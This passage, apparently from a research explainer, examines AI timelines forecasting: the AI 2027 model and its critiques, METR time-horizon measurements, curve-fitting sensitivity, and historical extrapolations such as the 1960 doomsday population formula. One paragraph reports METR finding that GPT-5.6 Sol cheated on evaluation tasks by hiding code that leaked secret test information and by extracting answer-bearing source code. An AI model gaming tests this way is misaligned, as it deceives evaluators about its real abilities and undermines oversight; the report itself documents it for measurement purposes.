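They then added about four months for AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also shortened the whole path to account for AI's help with research. This method gave Lifland a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

The second method began with METR's RE-Bench problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on them, then added months for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own estimates into the same model and got 2032.

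Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic was sure what shape the horizon trend would take. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

### Why today's horizon hardly matters

If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. Adding up the first n doublings gives:

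time for n doublings = 10 × T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds ten times the first doubling. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, which ends around the start of 2029. The horizon after t months is:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracketed term is zero, so the horizon is infinite. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

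The next table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold from different starting horizons, leaving out his other adjustments.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.3 | 64 months | 35 months |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
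| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing useful, but the superexponential curve puts it only eight months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with this as the starting horizon, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. Starting from 15 minutes, the wait is 73 months if the doubling time stays constant, 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time, and 22 months if each takes 20% less. The original model treated the 10% as exact, and titotal could find no explanation for the choice.

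In late 2025, the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. On a superexponential trend, a less capable AI is at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. An AI with a one-second horizon would then need almost 13 months for its first doubling and about ten years to reach the threshold.

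This answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make the forecast much more sensitive to measurement. Suppose METR had found that the horizon in early 2025 was 4 minutes and still doubling every 4.5 months. That would delay the threshold by more than eight months under steady doubling, but by less than two months under the superexponential curve, whose date would still depend mainly on the doubling time and the 10%.

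A commenter on titotal's post noticed that mixing the curves can also make the median earlier when the doubling time is more uncertain. If nearly all the superexponential simulations finish before the steady ones, they supply the first 45% of dates, and the median falls among the fastest ninth of the steady simulations. More uncertainty about the doubling time makes those fast simulations finish even sooner.

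### Many curves through the same points

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the first method and about five more in the second. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, that matched the past about equally well. One, a version of the superexponential curve, gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then.

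A further comparison used six curves, none of which Titotal endorsed. Someone could defend each curve by arguing that certain data points should count for more or less. The dates below are when the curves reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption about the trend | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
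| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project liked this comparison and said it would have suited its own blog, but it disagreed with titotal about how complex the model should be. Titotal preferred METR's plain exponential, arguing that so few data points couldn't support anything more complicated. The project thought a forecaster should include every effect likely to change the date, even one nobody had measured, because the alternative was to adjust for it by intuition afterwards.

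### Whether the trend has to steepen

Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent growth look faster than it was, and Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument. Another was the faster growth since 2024, but that could equally be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, or the start of a faster but still steady trend.

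In its reply, the AI Futures Project agreed that its reasoning had been underdeveloped, but still concluded that superexponential growth deserved a probability above 45%. Its main argument concerned AI that surpasses people. If an AI can do at least 80% of coding tasks at every length, its 80% horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must steepen before it arrives. METR's paper on time horizons had made the same argument.

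The success rate might instead keep falling as tasks get longer. To show why it might not, AI Futures Project imagined human coders sped up 100 times. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task, a sped-up one has time for 100 independent attempts and an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, though the coder must be able to tell which one worked. The project didn't rule out a finite horizon but thought an infinite one was more likely.

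Even then, it suggested, a superintelligent AI might have a horizon of a million years, and steady growth would reach that too late to match other forecasts of superintelligence. But a horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months reaches a million working years in about 2037, so this version of the argument persuades only people who already expect superintelligence before then.

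A second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long project to another. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* compares this with human programmers, who can write either both short and long programs or neither.

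Lifland tested the second argument on his own intuitions. He estimated how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling should need about 7% less progress than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. He settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly. His estimates suggest that the trend should steepen mainly beyond a few weeks, so a curve that steepens at the same rate from 15 minutes onwards doesn't quite match his reasoning.

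Titotal doubted that long tasks get easier for language models, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. Titotal also asked what would physically cause the late doublings, since on the median curve AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately.

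A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post argued that an AI only has to exceed what one person could do in a lifetime to be superhuman, so its time horizon doesn't need to be infinite. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, a little over 18 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach that level in early 2032. Large software projects with many workers can take 1,000 person-years, but matching that would add fewer than five doublings, or less than two years.

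The objection is right that a curve for the next few years can't be chosen on the grounds that the trend eventually reaches infinity. The trend could stay steady until an AI has passed every useful threshold and steepen only afterwards. The AI Futures Project itself called it conceivable that growth would stay close to exponential until near the end, though it expected the steepening to begin earlier.

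Some later evidence supports an earlier change. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2026, thought growth in the 50% horizon was already well into a superexponential phase. On well-specified software tasks, an AI can keep testing its work and fixing what fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The second argument relies on this kind of error correction, which requires a good test.

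### Errors in the code

Even the steady curve accelerated once the model included AI's help with research. In Lifland's median case, AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrived. Titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

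The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the gain above 1x to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06x instead of the intended 1.87x. For past dates, it gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed researchers down. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted past horizons much better. AI Futures Project attributed this partly to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

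Titotal found that the second method's most data-driven step had no direct effect on its result. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand and said were informed by the curve. The curve also needed an assumed maximum score, because a fit without one put the maximum close to the scores AI had already reached. The project later dropped RE-Bench from its model and said it had been included partly because time ran out.

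A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend didn't come from the forecast's model. Its caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and a bug also made the plotted curve differ from the caption. The authors apologised and noted that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so plotting it would have made the new AI results look even more favourable to their forecast.

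### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little empirical or theoretical support, and declined to offer another model. Given such uncertainty, titotal thought it better to choose plans that work in many different futures.

Lifland replied that nobody can avoid having a forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school would give up a lot now for benefits over a whole career. If they ignore AI, they are assuming that it won't change the legal profession soon, and if they avoid every long commitment, they are assuming that it might. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the chance of AGI evenly over 1,000 years or taking AI companies' forecasts somewhat seriously, and these lead to very different plans. AI Futures Project says that intuition combined with modeling is better than intuition alone.

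Two outside responses took intermediate positions. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but still defended using such models. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that much of the dispute was about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal's standard was sometimes too strict.

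In the strongest reply to Lifland, a commenter on titotal's post accepted that the forecasters' intuitions had some value but argued that functions chosen to match them add little independent evidence, even if the results look like extrapolations. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the modelling had changed his views and Kokotajlo's, so it probably did more than reproduce them.

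An explicit model therefore helps forecasters see what a belief implies and which assumption is responsible, but it provides much weaker support for the belief itself. It also cannot include a discovery that nobody has made. A commenter on the AI Futures Project reply, who works in AI safety, thought superintelligence would more likely than not need at least one more breakthrough. Such a breakthrough could take a year or several decades, and no amount of data on current models would narrow that range much.

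### Where the five-year revision came from

The corrections to the original model moved Lifland's median back 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug added nine months. The other 18 came from changes Lifland made in May 2025 after criticism from Peter Johnson. The largest change, which better accounted for research getting harder as it advances, added 13 months. Making superexponential growth more likely to start at longer horizons added another five.

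The replacement model of December 2025 moved the date again, bringing the total delay to about five years with Lifland's median parameters. About three of those years came from new equations for how research works. Weaker effects of AI on research accounted for two, and counting the computing power that experiments need accounted for one. Kokotajlo, who prefers different parameters, said in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post that his own date had moved only from about 2027 to 2029.

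This supports the sceptics' main claim. In eight months one author's forecast date moved by five years and another's by two, mainly because the model had changed. In April 2025 Lifland had used his judgement to set an all-things-considered median of 2030, later than either method's result, because he suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes. In December he told readers of AI Futures Project that 2030 now looked closer to the truth than those results.

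The revision also shows why publishing the model was worthwhile. Critics could find the bug because the code was public, and anyone who disagrees with the new date can see which assumption to dispute. They could not have checked a forecast of "2027" in this way if it had been published without a model.

### Evidence on the assumed feedback

The largest part of the revision concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which researchers can now study. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. The automated share of coding has risen, but a company can automate much of its programming without getting research results much faster.

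*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a common observation among researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, that AI can contribute to frontier research on its own, but only on the easier problems. It compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest goes quickly at first, and then people have to pick the rest. Each new AI model would likewise speed up research temporarily, whereas the AI 2027 model assumed a speed-up that kept growing.

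METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants had made 82 improvements that together cut the training time by a factor of 33. Making training 1% faster took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

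METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. People would have made about four 1% improvements for the same money, but the models made only small contributions. They started after people had already found many of the easy gains, so the test is better evidence of AI's ability to sustain research progress than of its total usefulness to a laboratory.

Cunningham and a METR colleague also wrote a paper with seven other economists on simple models of AI speeding up AI research. They wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate, according to METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

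If AI already speeds up research a great deal, the December 2025 revision underestimated the effect of early AI. But a speed-up measured over about a year could come from either a growing feedback loop or many easy improvements. If the loop is real, later measurements should show the speed-up continuing to grow as the models improve. If AI has mostly been making easy improvements, the speed-up should level off or shrink until a more capable model arrives.

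## How far past the observed data a trend can be carried

A forecaster who accepts all of METR's measurements may still not know how far to extend the trend. In spring 2026 the best model on METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours, or 4 hours according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is nearly 670 times as long as 3 hours, or 9.4 doublings (9.0 from 4 hours). Measurements at this success rate start with tasks of a few seconds in 2020 and cover only 11 or 12 doublings, so the forecast extends the trend by almost as many doublings as have been measured.

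Extending a trend past the observed data can produce a wrong forecast because of an error in the slope, the shape of the curve, the threshold, or the instrument that produced the data.

### The slope depends on where the line starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a different doubling time for each starting year. The table multiplies each one by the 9.4 doublings and counts forward from April 2026.

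| Data used | Doubling time | Wait | AI reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 61 months | Spring 2031 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 40 months | Summer 2029 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 28 months | Summer 2028 |

These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds a very similar trend at 80%. The three lines go through the same measurements, and the first and last dates are almost three years apart.

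The details of METR's method matter much less. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added that uncertainty to the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Over 9.4 doublings of four months each, a 10% change adds or removes less than four months.

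The slope was already steepening in 2025. In August of that year, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025 so far. Early in 2026, a METR forecaster calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 slope implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by spring.

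Still, the faster slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies raised reinforcement learning from a small share of their training computation to a large one. Going from 1% to 50%, for example, would multiply it by 50, even without growth in total computation, but after that the share could at most double. The post therefore predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. In its three projections, the doubling time stays at 3.5 months, returns to 7 months at once, or lengthens gradually to 7 months by the end of 2026. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours, the first projection would reach a working year around the end of 2028. The third would reach it in about spring 2031, only a few months before the second.

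Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025. He noticed that other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones nobody expected to be superexponential, which suggested a common cause outside the time-horizon measure.

There was little sign of the slowdown by autumn 2026. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which would put the doubling time at 3.7 months on OpenAI's figure and 4.3 months on Epoch AI's. Infobae reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, although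 they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

### The same points fit several shapes

METR found that an exponential fit the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped logistic curve, because the data show no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would move the curve's ceiling enormously.

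The algebra of the logistic curve shows how little the data can rule out. Such a curve starts as an exponential and falls below it by

shortfall = horizon / ceiling

At a horizon of 3 hours, a curve that will level off at 300 hours is 1% below the exponential, and one that will level off at 30 hours is 10% below. METR's error margins for recent models are far wider than either gap. Yet the first ceiling would limit AI to tasks of about two months of work, and the second to tasks shorter than a working week. The bend becomes easy to see only when the horizon is about half the ceiling, where the curve is one doubling behind the exponential. A good exponential fit up to 3 hours therefore provides almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling at 300 hours.

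A steepening curve is just as hard to confirm. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's superexponential trend gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project reports that the median moved to 2034 when he switched to a plain exponential and changed nothing else. But an exponential with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030, so a different choice of slope could remove most of the five-year difference between the two shapes.

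Early evidence against *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve turned out to be weaker than it first looked. METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the model, because the line in *AI 2027*'s graph stood at 4 hours by the end of that year. The line was wrong for December, but Mythos Preview reached or came close to 4 hours only a few months later. Going from 25 minutes to 3 or 4 hours in eight months means a doubling every 2.5 to 3 months, slightly faster than METR's fastest slope. This is weak evidence for acceleration, and it depends heavily on one unusually strong model.

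The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's capability index, which METR found had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of slope afterwards, can fit the public models, but the internal models don't fit that pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched well. METR's faster trend is 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. For the coming year, a forecaster would add 29 points on METR's reading, 25 on dprkay's, and 15 if Mythos was only a jump.

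### The threshold can move without any new data

Kokotajlo considered two time-horizon thresholds for an Automated Coder, one month and 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months from Mythos Preview's 3 hours, AI would reach the first in early 2028 and the second about 3.4 years later. Better measurement of the trend can't narrow this range, because the range comes from uncertainty about what an AI with a given horizon could do inside a company.

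The threshold also depends on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo thinks the natural reading of a one-week horizon is that a company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a week and use AI for much shorter ones. If the horizon grows along a steady exponential, there will always be some longer tasks for which the company should hire a person. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who insists on an exponential must therefore interpret a horizon differently, and may need a different threshold. He doubted that his 2034 date was a fair comparison because he had changed the curve but kept the old threshold.

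### METR's instrument near its limit

METR now marks every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite are that long. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

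METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly set an upper limit on its horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

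In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's task suite only at the 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He was right that there was room left, but there wasn't much at 80%. Going from the model's 80% time horizon of 3 or 4 hours to the suite's limit of 16 hours takes two doublings or slightly more, which would happen by about the end of 2026 if the recent trend continued. METR also has too few tasks to use much higher success rates instead.

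Cheating damaged the measurement in a different way. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure may mark down a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Depending on how these runs were counted, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress.

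The human completion times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is so small and biased, and the tasks so unlike real work, that we can learn almost nothing about future automation from the benchmark. METR itself has listed ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones: they are scored automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom do lasting harm.

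Most of these problems shift every horizon by a similar factor, so they don't change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one exception that outsiders can't test without more data from METR. If the people who did the long tasks were more skilled than those who did the short ones, METR would have underestimated how long the long tasks take, and true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Kokotajlo had raised the same concern, and also noted that the curve fitting can lower a model's reported horizon when the model improves at some group of tasks.

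Kokotajlo feared that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027. Each doubling of task length doubles the work needed to time people, so timing three people on one year-long task would take three years of work in total. He warned that without such measurements, people might be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or heading for infinity.

METR has moved towards other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model within a budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. Some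 capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones, so it can measure more capable models before it becomes unreliable. But METR estimated how long people would take on the added tasks, so the top of the scale now depends more on judgement than the bottom does.

### How benchmark hours convert into working hours

A longer benchmark still wouldn't show how much ordinary work an AI can do. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing research tasks for their staff. At an 80% success rate, the agents could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index and METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold because it times people who are new to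 a project, and experts who know the project work faster.

A constant gap of this size is about five doublings, or 20 months. Some forecasts already allow for much of it. Lifland's threshold for *AI 2027* included a factor of 20 between real work and METR's scale, and Naam's factors would add at most one more doubling. Kokotajlo's later threshold of one year seems more likely to be too low. If Naam's factors still applied at that length, a working year on METR's scale would correspond to only 50 or 60 hours of real work, and a company seems unlikely to give up its programmers for that.

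Naam thinks the gap is growing, since the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% by autumn. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. Since 35% is higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, the task length at a 23% success rate more than doubled in well under a year.

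Both trends can be real if AI is getting better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress. Either way, a single slope from METR's chart can't represent growth at every success rate in real work.

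### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Forecasters who don't know what will end a trend sometimes use its age. AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb, inspired by Lindy's Law, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument in 1993 that turns the rule into a probability. For a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is:

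P = T / (T + t)

The derivation assumes we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least another t years only if its total life is at least T + t, which means the fraction that has passed is at most T / (T + t). The probability of that is also T / (T + t), which is one half when t equals T.

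The next table gives the results at the end of 2026 for a trend that began at the start of 2019, when METR's data begin, and for one that began at the start of 2024, when growth sped up.

| Trend continues for at least | Dated from 2019 (T = 8) | Dated from 2024 (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more year | 89% | 75% |
| 2 more years | 80% | 60% |
| 5 more years | 62% | 38% |
| 10 more years | 44% | 23% |
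| 30 more years | 21% | 9% |

The starting date also sets the slope, and a steeper slope can offset a shorter history. On the 2019 trend, AI reaches a one-year horizon in spring 2031, a little over four years after the end of 2026, and the trend has about a 65% chance of lasting that long. On the 2024 trend, AI reaches it in summer 2028. That trend is younger but has to last only another year and a half, so its chance is also about 65%. When the threshold is close, the faster trend's short history alone is not enough reason to reject it.

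AI Futures Project uses the rule to justify extending METR's line for at least a few years, but says it would never confidently extend it for thirty. Its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, though the group acknowledges that the further they run, the more likely reality is to depart from the model.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment. People start extrapolating a trend when it becomes striking, which may well be near its fastest stretch. The rule also leaves out everything known about causes, such as how much room reinforcement learning has left to grow. Nor does it indicate whether a trend will end by speeding up or slowing down, which matters more for a milestone date than the end itself.

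### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

A much older trend shows how badly the rule can fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

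As the year approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The curve was based on the idea that people can help one another survive, so the percentage growth rate rises with the population instead of staying constant, as it does in exponential growth.

Nobody expected the population to become infinite, and the date was partly a provocation in support of population control. But the formula was a serious fit to almost 2,000 years of data. By the duration rule, a trend that old had a 97% chance of lasting another 66 years.

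| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The day passed in November 2026 with a little over 8 billion people alive. Judged by population totals alone, the formula looked slightly cautious until the mid-1990s. The growth rate showed the problem much earlier, peaking in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper, and falling below the rate the formula required by 1980.

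For most of history, extra food and better technology meant that more children survived, and the larger population then produced more food and technology. In the twentieth century, richer and better-educated people with access to contraception chose to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, which broke the feedback loop. The fitted data, two thousand years of population totals, contained almost no information about this change because the choice had never been common enough to affect them.

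### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, returned to this kind of curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He modelled world economic output since 10,000 BCE instead of population. His equation includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible paths and allows for long stretches of slow growth. Its median date for infinite output was 2047.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal prediction. He showed that a version of his model with exhaustible natural resources could collapse after growing explosively.

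Although 2047 is still two decades away, we can check the predicted growth rate now, as we could with population. On the simplest hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047, output grows at an annual rate of 1 / (2047 − year), which is 5% in 2027, 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2042. Actual world growth was around 5% a year in the 1960s and has been nearer 3% in recent decades. Roodman's random shocks can accommodate this slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't refute his model, but growth hasn't accelerated for half a century. Falling birth rates are a large part of the explanation here too, because extra output stopped leading to extra people who could have new ideas.

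AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. If output can buy machines that do research, as in GATE, then more output again means more researchers, and growth might return to the old curve or exceed it. A long record is strong evidence about the future only while the mechanism that produced it still operates, and for nearly all of the twelve thousand years of output data, the only researchers were people. The case for a return to the old curve therefore rests on what AI can do rather than on that record.

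### Formulas for minds outside the human range

The later stages of the AI Futures Model require an extrapolation that no trend supports. The model assumes that every three standard deviations of research taste multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7. This rule has to hold up to nine standard deviations, roughly where the model places a Superintelligent AI Researcher.

It isn't clear what nine standard deviations above the median means. In a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is three standard deviations above the median, so a large AI company could employ one. Only about one in 10^19 is nine standard deviations above, and about 10^11 people have ever been born. AI Futures Project defines the unit by imagining unlimited samples from the process that produces human researchers, for example on parallel Earths, but nobody can observe what such a person would achieve.

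A straight line would also agree with the human data but give a very different answer far beyond them. If value rose by 2.7 for every three standard deviations, instead of exponentially, it would still be 1 at the median and 3.7 at three standard deviations. Halfway between, the two curves differ only modestly, with the straight line at 2.4 and the exponential at 1.9. At nine standard deviations, the straight line gives about 9 and the exponential about 50. With the straight line, better taste would raise the value of each experiment about 2.5-fold in the takeoff from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a Superintelligent AI Researcher, instead of almost 14-fold. The project's small survey can't settle which curve is right, because the respondents could judge only researchers they had known.

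The model's formula for combining labour with computing power has a similar problem. Its parameters come from guesses about how today's human staff would fare with, say, ten times as much computing power. An AI far better than any of them might get the same information from much smaller experiments. In that case the formula would underestimate the speed of research, whereas the exponential in taste may overestimate it, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

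Evidence about AI's research judgement is only starting to appear. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. On both tasks, public models in late 2026 showed worse judgement than skilled people, though these are only two tests and models can improve quickly. There are no data yet on how much an experiment gains from judgement far above the human range.

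## How forecasters state where their models should fail

Nobody has data on research judgement far above the human range, so a forecaster who applies a formula there has to tell readers how far to trust it. People who build milestone models usually publish such warnings with their predicted dates. A precise warning shows readers which part of a forecast to discount, and later helps them decide whether a wrong forecast came from a bad model or from using a reasonable model outside the range where it is valid.

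### What forecasters warn about

Some forecasters give a limit in years. AI Futures Project would not confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years, which from December 2025 would be to the end of 2055. With Lifland's settings at the time, the model's median was late 2030, well within that limit, but its 90th percentile was 2062, so more than a tenth of his simulated dates fell after 2055. A reader who accepts the limit can use the median, but can take the dates after 2055 to mean only "not within thirty years".

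Korinek and colleagues apply their limit more strictly by ending their economic scenarios at 2030. The main reason they give is that their model does not allow for rapid progress in robotics.

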